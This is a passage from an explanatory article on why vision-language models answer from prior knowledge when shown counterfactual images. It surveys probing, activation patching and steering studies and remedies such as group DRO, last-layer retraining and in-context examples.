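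The yes/no format wasn't the only reason for these definite answers. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option and removed the image, six of the seven models never chose it, and the other chose it 11% of the time. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B did choose it for about 80% of the pictures that were mostly random noise, so they could apparently respond to a bad image even though they couldn't do so when the image was missing.

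### Which explanations can a tester rule out?

These controls answer different questions, so a tester usually needs more than one.

| Control | Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image without comment | The answer changes | That the question alone was enough | Whether the model used the object or its surroundings |
| Blur the whole image | The answer changes, though blurring the region didn't change it | That the model ignored the image | Whether other parts of the image justified the answer |
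| Ask the same question about two images with different answers | Both answers are right | That the model always gives the usual answer | Whether it used the relevant region |
| Replace the object | The answer stays the same | That the answer was justified | Whether the model missed the new object or gave too much weight to the scene |
| Compare accuracy with random guessing | Accuracy is far above it | That luck explains the whole score | Whether luck explains a particular answer |

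General knowledge is the hardest explanation to separate from use of the image, because both usually lead to the same answer. Only an image that contradicts that knowledge, such as one of a blue banana, would show which the model used.

Luck is easier to measure over many questions than in a single answer. Zhang labels an answer "lucky" if it is right and confident but has low sensitivity, yet such an answer may rest on good evidence elsewhere in the picture. Low sensitivity doesn't reliably predict mistakes either. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate was 10.5% on the least sensitive fifth of questions and zero on the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% and 25%. A tester could check whether a particular multiple-choice answer was a guess by asking the question several times with the options in a different order. A model that is guessing should often change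 its choice, though one that has memorised the answer would not.

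## Is the visual evidence lost inside the model, or present and overruled?

Information about large, plain features, such as an extra leg or a strange colour, usually survives all the way through the models that researchers have examined. It is less clear whether a model always turns that information into the number or word needed to answer the question. Vision encoders do, however, lose some fine detail.

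There are two main explanations for why a VLM might answer that a five-legged horse has four legs. The model may fail to detect the extra leg, so that little trace of it remains by the time the answer forms, and the model falls back on the usual number. Or the model's internal vectors may contain information about the extra leg that doesn't affect the answer.

If the leg is lost, nobody should be able to recover it from those vectors, and no adjustment to the language model should help. If it is present but unused, another program should be able to find it, and changing how the language model handles the vectors should improve the answer without new information about the picture. Failure to use evidence can also produce the opposite mistake, as when a model asked for the usual colour of a watermelon's rind answers "red". That model must have perceived the doctored picture. *Does It Fail to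 See or Fail to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) points out that VLMs also struggle with questions that require knowledge they don't have, which neither explanation covers.

Testing these predictions requires looking inside the language model. The model keeps a vector for each position in its input, including every image patch and every piece of the question, and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads carry information between positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to choose the next word. Information about a leg can therefore be present in the image positions but not affect the answer if no attention head carries it to the last position.

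### Redrawing the picture from the model's vectors

In the VLMBias study, a linear probe detected an extra leg from the vectors of a small VLM that nearly always answered "four". But the probe was trained on altered pictures, so it may have detected traces of the editing rather than the leg itself.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem in *Seeing or Knowing?* by reconstructing the whole picture. They ran ordinary photographs through a VLM with fixed weights and kept only the last layer's vectors at the image positions. They trained a small network and an image generator to redraw each photograph from these vectors, then ran the altered animals from VLMBias through the VLM and redrew them the same way. The generator had trained only on ordinary photographs, so any bias it had learned would have favoured the usual number of legs.

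Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93.4% of those for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. When asked directly, all three models got almost none of these animals right. Altered colours, sizes and weights also remained in 92% to 98% of pictures, in samples of 50 each.

This is strong evidence that these models don't lose the extra leg. It is weaker evidence that they compute the right number and then overrule it, because redrawing an animal requires only the shapes and positions of its legs. The model may preserve all five legs, as a photograph does, without ever computing how many there are.

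### When does the evidence reach the answer?

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained a probe for each layer to read a count from one to nine from the vector at the last position, where the answer forms. They then looked at cases where the VLM gave the usual number for an altered picture. In 49.8% of these cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 62.5% for the 7B version, a reliable probe in at least one middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50%. In later layers, the usual number became more probable than the true one.

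So the right number was apparently available in about half of the failures. In the rest, the model may have lost the evidence or never counted the parts, or the probe may have missed the number. The estimate of half could be too high, because the probes were small neural networks, which are more powerful than linear probes and may have done some of the counting themselves. A case also qualified if any one layer passed the test, which makes accidental passes more likely.

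A probe can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. For that, researchers use activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another. Zhou and colleagues applied it to 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures and six of the altered ones. For each pair, they:

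1. ran the model on the three-legged ostrich and saved the vector at the last position in one layer;
2. ran it on the two-legged ostrich, but replaced the vector at the same point with the saved one;
3. let the remaining layers finish, and measured how far the output had moved from "two" towards "three".

The margin is the model's score for the altered number minus its score for the usual one. Swapping the vector in the early and middle layers had almost no effect on it. A swap after layer 26 of the 36 (numbered from 0) raised the margin by 0.07, and a swap after layer 27 raised it by 0.22. Nearly all of the increase between those two layers came from the attention step in layer 27. A swap in the last layer raised the margin by 0.30.

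Zhou and colleagues conclude that the evidence is available in the middle layers but influences the answer only late. But the small effect of early swaps is ambiguous, because later attention heads can still read the ordinary picture from the image positions, which the swap leaves unchanged. The result for the last layer is easier to interpret, because no processing follows it and the swap passes on the full effect of the edit. Since these scores are on a logarithmic scale, 0.30 means that adding or removing a part multiplied the ratio of the true number's probability to the usual number's by only about 1.35. For an observer with a clear view of three legs, that factor should be far higher.

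Retraining gives further evidence that the language model causes some of the errors. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the language-model part of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VLMBias pairs, which raised its accuracy on the pictures they analysed from 11.6% to 65.2%. The vision encoder must already have supplied enough information for many of these answers, unless the model memorised them. That is a real possibility, since the training pictures came from the same collection.

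They also blurred the pictures from twelve benchmarks in seven steps. Depending on the model, 29% to 48% of answers stayed the same at every step, even though the last step left no visible outlines. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, 93.3% of one model's unchanged answers were correct. This high rate is unsurprising because these were the same answers the model gave to the clear pictures, and 92.7% of all its answers to clear pictures were correct.

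In *CounterCount*, strengthening attention to the counted parts helped some models. However, *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that the deeper layers of VLMs often attend to the right part of the image even when the answer is wrong.

### Models that can't ignore the picture

VLMs tend to make the opposite mistake with recoloured objects. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) changed the colours of everyday objects and the relative sizes of pairs, so that a strawberry might be blue or smaller than a fly. They asked three 7B models either about the objects shown ("What color is this strawberry?") or about such objects in general ("What color are most strawberries?").

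The models correctly answered 82% to 84% of the questions about the colour of "this" object, so they could detect the altered colour. On the questions about "most" objects, accuracy was 84% to 87% with ordinary pictures but only 38% to 47% with recoloured ones. Many of the wrong answers gave the colour in the picture.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also examined how the answer develops by applying the model's final step, which turns a vector into word probabilities, to the vectors from earlier layers. When they asked LLaVA-NeXT about "most" strawberries and showed it a blue one, "red" became more probable in the middle and later layers before "blue" overtook it near the end. The lead changed at least once in 58% of LLaVA-NeXT's colour questions, but in only 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's.

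Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, found that models also tend to follow the picture when it shows an odd scene. They gave models an unfinished sentence such as "The wolf is howling at the". With no picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across more than 430 sentences, the usual word remained more probable than the picture's word in only 27% of cases for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma3-12B. The method slightly favours the picture, because the researchers compared the usual word with whichever suitable word had the highest probability once the picture was added.

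In LLaVA-NeXT, attention steps mostly favoured the word that matched the picture, while MLPs mostly favoured the usual word. The 20 attention heads that most strongly supported the picture's word placed 61% of their attention weight on the image, compared with 29% for the 20 that most strongly supported the usual word. Ortu and colleagues report shifting the answers in either direction by changing the weights of these heads.

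*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* tests more directly which heads a model needs. It compares runs on the same recoloured picture with two questions, one about the colour "here" and one about the usual colour, and copies parts of one run into the other. The effect of each copy is

restoration = (patched gap − original gap) ÷ (source gap − original gap)

where the gap is the score for the usual colour minus the score for the colour shown. Suppose the gap is −6 when the question is about the colour here and +4 when it is about the usual colour. If copying one head's output from the second run into the first changes the gap from −6 to −1, the restoration is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. That head alone carries half of the difference between the runs.

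Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had a substantial effect, and most were in the second half of the network. When the researchers zeroed the output of the heads that promoted the switch, 68% to 96% of the correct answers about the usual colour changed, compared with only 0.8% to 7.5% of the correct answers about the colour shown. They conclude that following the picture is the default and that answering from knowledge requires these few heads to override that default.

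That conclusion may depend on how the researchers found the heads. The two runs differed only in the question, so some heads may mainly respond to the word "usually". Removing those heads would make the model answer as if the question were about the picture. When the researchers instead changed the picture and kept the question fixed, removing the heads they found changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the colour shown. The picture's influence still seems more robust, but the difference is smaller. The same asymmetry appeared with odd scenes from WHOOPS!, although only 17 to 33 examples per model were suitable.

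### Steering along one direction

If a model has both the answer shown in the picture and the answer from common knowledge available, adjusting its vectors might let us choose between them. Li and colleagues tested this with WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 examples in which the two answers differ, such as a picture of the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. They asked each question twice, telling the model first to consider only the image and then to ignore the image, and checked which answer it assigned a higher probability. A model that guesses would be right both times in 25% of examples, while one that ignores the instruction would never be right both times because it would favor the same answer each time.

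The table gives averages for six open models. In the last row, a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by desert" replaces the picture.

| Condition | Follows the evidence when it should | Ignores it when it should | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with instructions | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuned model, with instructions | 62.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% |
| Steered model, without instructions | 54.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% |
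| Original model, sentence instead of picture | 73.9% | 69.5% | 43.4% |

The original models did worse than guessing because they often gave the same answer to both instructions. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned them only on examples about surroundings and similar facts, the models also improved on colour, size and counting, but hardly at all on weight.

To steer a model, they used activation patching to locate the layers where the choice between picture and knowledge takes place. They then trained a vector **u** of length one so that replacing only the part of the model's vector **h** that lies along **u** would switch the answer. After that, they could set this part to a fixed value *c*:

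new **h** = **h** − (**u** · **h**)**u** + *c***u**

The product **u** · **h** measures how far **h** extends along **u**. The formula removes that part, the projection of **h** onto **u**, and puts *c* in its place. If **h** is (3, 5), **u** is (1, 0) and *c* is −2, the new vector is (−2, 5). The choice of *c* moves the model towards either the picture or its knowledge, while the part of **h** at right angles to **u** stays the same.

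Steering more than doubled the share of examples in which the model got both answers right. Steering in a random direction reduced that share to 5.9%, so the improvement depends on which direction is used. But even when steered towards the picture, the models preferred the answer that matched it in only 54.7% of examples. If the right answer were always available but overruled, we would expect steering to make the models prefer it more often.

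Golovanevsky and colleagues used a simpler method. They averaged the difference between the model's vectors for "this" and "most" questions and added the result to the vector at the last position. On colour questions that the models had got wrong, this changed 90% to 94% of the answers from the usual colour to the one shown, but only 46% to 57% in the other direction. For size, the rates were 67% to 86% and 28% to 52%, respectively. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because they report results from the layers where steering worked best.

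### Why colour and leg counts give different results

The studies addressed different questions, so their results seem to conflict on whether the picture or background knowledge determines a model's answer. The table shows how often models answered correctly about altered pictures.

| Study | Altered feature | What the question asked for | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Colour | The colour shown | 82–84% |
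| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Colour | The usual colour | 38–47% |
| *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* | Colour | The usual colour | 18–56% |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Relative size | The size shown | 82–94% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Number of parts | The number shown | 3% |

Li and colleagues found the same split within one set of models. The models favoured the picture for colour and size, but favoured their knowledge for counts, weight and surroundings. One possible reason is that expectations about leg counts are stronger than those about colours, so by Bayes' rule they would take more evidence to overcome.

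A strong expectation is unlikely to be the main obstacle to counting, because it should have caused trouble with sentences too. When a sentence stated the altered fact, the original models got both answers right in 60.4% of the counting examples and 49.1% of the colour examples, compared with 2.8% and 32.8% with pictures. The need to count seems to matter more. A sentence gives the number, but a model shown a picture of five legs has to count them, a step that colour doesn't require.

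Li and colleagues emphasise that their models have the evidence but can't control its use, but they also explain the differences between attributes by how accessible the visual evidence is. Both points can be true if information about the legs survives in the image positions but the number five often doesn't reach the last position strongly enough. That would also explain why some models did badly at counting plain rectangles, about which they had no particular expectation.

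The wording of the question also matters. Changing "this" to "most" changes the correct answer, but models only partly adjust. Results also vary by model. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual colour of a recoloured object 17.7% of the time in its 3B version and 55.7% in its 7B version. LLaVA-NeXT, also a 7B model, did so 21.7% of the time.

Answers tended to follow knowledge for surroundings in WhatIfVis, but they tended to follow the picture for the odd scenes that Ortu and colleagues used. This disagreement remains unexplained, though the two studies used different models, pictures and ways of choosing the competing answers. Expectations about a famous landmark may also be stronger than those about what a wolf howls at.

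### Fine detail does get lost

Li and colleagues limited their study to coarse features because earlier research had shown that vision encoders discard fine textures and small objects. In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues looked for pairs of visibly different photographs to which CLIP gave nearly the same vector, but to which a second encoder, trained on images without captions, gave clearly different vectors. They then wrote the MMVP benchmark, a set of questions whose answers differed between the two photographs, such as which way a dog was facing. People found the questions easy, but the leading VLMs of the time did badly.

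This kind of loss is unsurprising, since CLIP's training rewards only details that help match a picture to its caption. Many encoders also shrink the picture before processing it, which can lose more detail. A distant road sign may then cover only part of one patch, and if the encoder loses the sign, steering the language model cannot recover it. Penghao Wu and Saining Xie showed in 2024 that VLMs often missed small objects in large photographs and did better with a method that searched for the relevant region and enlarged it.

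Fur and other textures also looked softer in the redrawn animals than in the originals. That detail could have been lost in the encoder, the language model or the image generator. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* cites Benlin Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that visual information deteriorates in the later layers of the language model, so some information can get past the encoder and still be lost. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* found that encoders register a local blur even when the model's answer hardly changes, so not every failure on a small region is a failure to perceive it.

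### Small models with open weights

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with two to twelve billion parameters. Researchers need access to a model's internal vectors to probe, patch or steer it, and companies don't normally provide this for their leading commercial models. The largest VLMs also miscounted the altered animals, so they may have the same weaknesses, but their mistakes could have a different cause.

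Model size could shift the balance between visual evidence and background knowledge in either direction. In all three model families that Li and colleagues tested, the larger version had a bigger gap between its scores with sentences and with pictures. In Qwen3.5, the gap grew from 18 points at 4B to 56 at 9B. Larger models may therefore improve faster at following text than at using pictures, though two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

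The WhatIfVis tests also required an immediate answer. A model that reasons first can describe the picture part by part, which gives it a chance to count before it answers. Later steps can then use the written description, much as the smaller models used the sentences that helped them. But if the first description gives the horse four legs, later steps may repeat the mistake.

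## What makes models rely more on the object, and at what cost?

Developers who know which cue misleads an image classifier can make it rely much more on the object, either by varying that cue in training or by labeling the images in which the cue fails. No remedy for VLMs is as reliable, though worked examples in the prompt help some large models a good deal. Most remedies reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, because the usual surroundings and the usual facts normally point to the right answer.

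### Varying the training images

The simplest remedy is to paste each training object onto a random background, so that the background no longer predicts the label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) measured the effect by training a ResNet-50 on each of four versions of Waterbirds. The table gives the worst-group accuracy for each version.

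| Training images | Tested on birds with backgrounds | Tested on birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Plain grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Random backgrounds helped far more than no backgrounds, presumably because a network only learns to ignore misleading forests if its training images include them. The last column shows that all four networks could recognise the birds, even the one whose training images contained no exceptions. All four had first been trained on ImageNet, which probably helped.

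Pasting objects onto random backgrounds requires an outline of every object, and it removes only the cue the developer has thought of. For example, it would not stop a model from relying on a hospital's metal token in an X-ray.

The equivalent for VLMs is to train them on counterfactual images with the correct answers. This greatly improved the small model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned, but they tested it on pictures from the same collection as the training images. Good counterfactual images are also hard to make. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had two people check 936 edited images and kept only 510. For leg counts, they kept 110 of 302.

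### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

objective = minimum over the network's weights of [maximum over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)]

Suppose that training could produce either of two classifiers for cows and camels.

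| Group | Share of images | Loss if it relies on the ground | Loss if it relies on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 47.5% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Cows on sand | 2.5% | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| Camels on sand | 47.5% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Camels on grass | 2.5% | 1.80 | 0.30 |
| Average over all images | | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Worst group | | 2.00 | 0.35 |

Ordinary training selects the classifier that relies on the ground because its average loss is lower (0.14 versus 0.21). Group DRO compares the loss on each classifier's worst group, so it selects the one that relies on shape (0.35 versus 2.00). In practice, group DRO gives more weight during training to images from the groups that currently have the highest loss.

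Group DRO fails if the network memorises the exceptions, because the training loss is then near zero in every group. With the usual settings, its worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore either stopped training early or heavily penalised large weights. With early stopping, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 88.3% on the photographs and 86.0% on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was 2.8 points lower than that of ordinary training with early stopping on the photographs, and 0.6 points lower on Waterbirds.

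Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test images. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding *C*/√*n* to each group's training loss, where *n* is the number of images in the group and *C* is a constant, so that training gives more weight to small groups.

Group DRO requires a group label, such as "waterbird on land", for every training image, but not for the images the trained model later classifies.

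### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has already learned what the birds look like, it may not need complete retraining. Its last layer is a linear classifier applied to the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of images in which all groups were equally common. They did this ten times on different balanced samples, using a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and averaged the resulting layers.

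The table compares this method with others. Just Train Twice uses a first network to find likely exceptions, then gives them more weight when training a second network. The validation images are a smaller set that developers normally use to choose settings.

| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Celebrities, worst group | Celebrities, average |
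|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| New last layer | No | Yes | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Retraining only the last layer worked about as well as group DRO and needed far fewer labels. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy in the worst group by 18 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points. The drop in the average applies where birds on unusual backgrounds are as rare as they were in training.

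A new last layer can only reweight features that the network has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment, in which each image had a digit stacked on a second picture. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks did not use the second picture and scored 0% in the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the second picture's content when that picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did much worse with cars and trucks. If the digit did not match the label in even 1% of the training images, a new last layer recovered all three kinds of content almost as well as a network trained on the second picture alone.

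### Separating an object from its usual company

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, wanted to recognise an object without its usual context and lose nothing when that context is present. In one collection, 2,209 images show skis with a person and only 29 show skis alone. To find such pairs, they compared a standard classifier's average confidence with and without the companion:

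bias = average probability of "ski" with a person ÷ average probability of "ski" without one

They first tried penalising overlap between the attribution maps for the skis and the person, so that the classifier would use different parts of the picture for each. This helped the classifier recognise skis without a person but sometimes made it worse at recognising them with one, perhaps because the area around the person contains useful evidence about the skis.

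They then split the network's final features into two halves. When a training image shows skis without a person, the program replaces the second half with its recent average and updates only the weights on the first half, so the first half has to learn what skis look like on their own. All other images train both halves, and the finished classifier uses both. Because skis rarely appear alone, each image of them alone counts about 8.7 times as much as usual (√(2,209 ÷ 29)). Singh and colleagues report significant gains for objects without their usual companions and no harm when the companions are present.

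The method needs only a list of the objects in each image, not outlines or separate group labels. But that list must include the misleading context. If a collection has labels for skis but not for snow, the program can't find the images of skis without snow.

### Contrastive decoding and close-ups

Some remedies leave the trained model unchanged. Contrastive decoding, which Sicong Leng and colleagues adapted for VLMs in 2023, has the model score each possible next word twice, once with the clear picture and once with a very noisy copy. A preference that remains with the noisy copy probably comes from expectation, so the method subtracts it:

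adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with clear picture − *a* × score with noisy picture

The number *a* sets the strength of the correction. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a constant. Suppose that the noisy copy leaves only the prior, and that the clear picture adds evidence to it. Then

adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × (prior + evidence) − *a* × prior = prior + (1 + *a*) × evidence

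The method therefore keeps the prior but gives the evidence more weight. When *a* is 1, it squares the likelihood ratio. If a system extracted evidence of only 10 to 1 for the drill from the sharp bathroom photograph, squaring would raise this to 100 to 1, enough to overcome the 19 to 1 odds against a drill. But suppose a hair dryer seen from an odd angle gives evidence of 5 to 1 for a drill. Without squaring, the prior would rightly outweigh this evidence. Squaring raises it to 25 to 1, and the system wrongly answers "drill".

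The method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's hardest questions from about 79% to 81%. In 2025, Hao Yin and colleagues argued that such gains come largely from shifting the model's answers toward "yes" or "no" overall, not from better use of the image.

Cropping and zooming tools instead give the model a larger view of the relevant region. They can recover details that were too small for the vision encoder, but they don't help a model that detects five legs and still answers "four". In Sun and colleagues' tests, close-ups clearly helped only the two commercial models. A crop can also remove the surroundings that would have made a small object recognizable.

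### Worked examples in the prompt

A user can also start the prompt with worked examples, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. This method, called in-context learning, doesn't change the model's weights. Wang and colleagues used it to test whether VLMs fail because they can't do a task or because they default to the usual answer. If a model can do the task but defaults to the usual answer, examples should help mostly with counterfactual images.

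Wang and colleagues tested models on five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming a traffic sign's shape, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. The main set has 650 ordinary and 510 counterfactual images. Gemini generated or redrew the ordinary images too, so a model couldn't tell the two kinds apart by signs of generation alone. Each prompt contained up to 32 examples, which mixed both kinds of image and included each possible answer about equally often. They averaged results over ten sets of examples and switched the models' reasoning off.

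With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on counterfactual images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on counterfactual images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. We would expect this if examples helped the models set aside the usual answer. The 4B and 8B versions gained less, and their gains differed less between the two kinds of image.

The table shows the change in accuracy with 16 examples, in points, for five models on both kinds of image together.

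| Model | Legs | Colour | Shape | Direction | Relative position | Reported overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +34.4 | +9.6 | +5.8 | +10.3 | −0.8 | +11.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +20.7 | +11.5 | +9.8 | +6.7 | +3.0 | +9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +16.6 | +13.4 | +16.7 | +44.5 | +6.5 | +30.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | +0.6 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +3.2 | +6.2 | +18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +1.0 | +3.8 | +4.4 | +3.2 | −1.2 | +15.5 |

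For the last two models, the paper reports an overall gain larger than the gain on any single task, which is impossible if the overall gain is an average of these tasks. Weighting the tasks by their number of images gives average gains of about 3 and 2 points. The benefit is therefore less general than the paper claims, and for counting legs it appears in only three of the five models.

Some of Qwen3.5-27B's gain also has little to do with overcoming expectations. Its accuracy in judging the direction of simple drawn objects with coloured markers rose from 15.0% without examples to 99.9% with them, so the examples probably clarified what the question meant.

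For leg counts, Wang and colleagues checked what it was about the examples that helped Qwen3-VL-32B.

| The 16 examples | Leg questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals, with leg counts | 54.4% |
| Flat shapes, with counts | 43.5% |
| Animals, with colours | 34.6% |
| Traffic signs, with shapes | 25.2% |
| Leg-count examples with blank images | 28.4% |

A longer prompt alone didn't help, but examples of counting flat shapes produced about half the full gain. The model could apparently take the instruction to count from the shape examples and apply it to legs.

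Another experiment gives more direct evidence that recognising the animal causes errors. Wang and colleagues gave the model no examples and blocked the image vectors that seemed to encode the animal's identity. Accuracy at counting legs rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of random vectors lowered it to 28.2%. In Gemma-4-31B, blocking the identity vectors raised accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%.

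Examples can't replace a missing skill. When the models had to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others. Examples also lowered the accuracy of the two larger Qwen3-VL models on ordinary animals' legs, by 7.0 and 6.3 points. Prompts with 16 or 32 examples can exceed 100,000 tokens (pieces of text or images), so they are slow and expensive. Small models may also handle long prompts poorly. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on direction fell from 64.2% to 22.3% with 16 examples.

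In Vo and colleagues' study, two labelled animals and a hint helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit in that study to too few examples and too little variety in the answers. From one normal and one five-legged animal, a model can learn to avoid the usual number without learning to count, and o4-mini mostly switched to other wrong numbers. When the examples include every answer from one to five, counting is the simplest rule that fits them. This explanation is plausible, and larger models improved with more examples. But Wang and colleagues didn't test o4-mini or compare varied answers with unvaried ones, so the difference may also come from the models.

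### Writing the expectations into the system

Developers can also choose a prior and build it in. 3DP3, a system that Nishad Gothoskar and colleagues presented in 2021, contains an explicit probabilistic model of how solid objects produce the distances a depth camera measures. It assumes that objects often rest on surfaces or on each other, and it searches for the arrangement of 3D shapes that best explains the measurements.

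Suppose a camera measures a mug's height with an error whose standard deviation is 1 centimetre, and the prior odds are 99 to 1 that the mug is resting on the table rather than hovering at the measured height. If the camera places the mug 1 centimetre above the table, the measurement favours hovering by only 1.6 to 1, so resting remains about 60 times as probable. At 5 centimetres, the measurement favours hovering by about 270,000 to 1, which outweighs the prior.

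Gothoskar and colleagues found that 3DP3 estimated the positions and orientations of objects more accurately than neural networks did, and worked better when objects touched or partly hid one another. Its developers can inspect and change the assumption about support, which they can't easily do with a prior spread across a network's weights. But the system needs depth measurements and models of the objects' shapes, and its assumptions about contact provide no information about other kinds of facts, such as how many legs a dog has.

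### What ignoring the context would cost

Zhang and colleagues found that people named only 14% of the smallest objects without the surrounding photograph, far fewer than with it. A system that always ignored context would lose that benefit, though it would lose very little on large, clear objects.

Networks trained on ordinary photographs also lose accuracy when the background is replaced. On one dataset, Sehwag and colleagues measured a drop from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textured ones. On another, accuracy fell from 94% to 85% with white backgrounds and to 74% with textures. These drops overstate the value of context, because the networks had rarely seen objects against such backgrounds.

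Retraining can make a model rely more on the object with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures with random backgrounds, it did better on new random backgrounds. Including ordinary pictures in the retraining set mostly preserved its accuracy on ordinary photographs. They attribute the small remaining loss to the fact that the background helps predict the right answer in those photographs.

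Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on where people will use the model. In the cow and camel example, a model that uses only shape misclassifies 10% of the animals on any ground. Because a model that follows the ground misclassifies every animal on unusual ground, using shape is more accurate only if more than 10% of the animals are on unusual ground.

Models should rely on context heavily when the object is small, blurred or partly hidden, and very little when it is clear, rather than ignore context altogether. Contrastive decoding with a fixed *a* doesn't make this distinction, because it strengthens the evidence from a blurred object as much as from a clear one. CRTNet comes closer, because it estimates its confidence in the object before adding context. It kept much of the benefit of context for small objects, but it still gave misleading scenes too much weight, since it recognised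 even large objects less often in a scene that didn't fit than with no scene at all.
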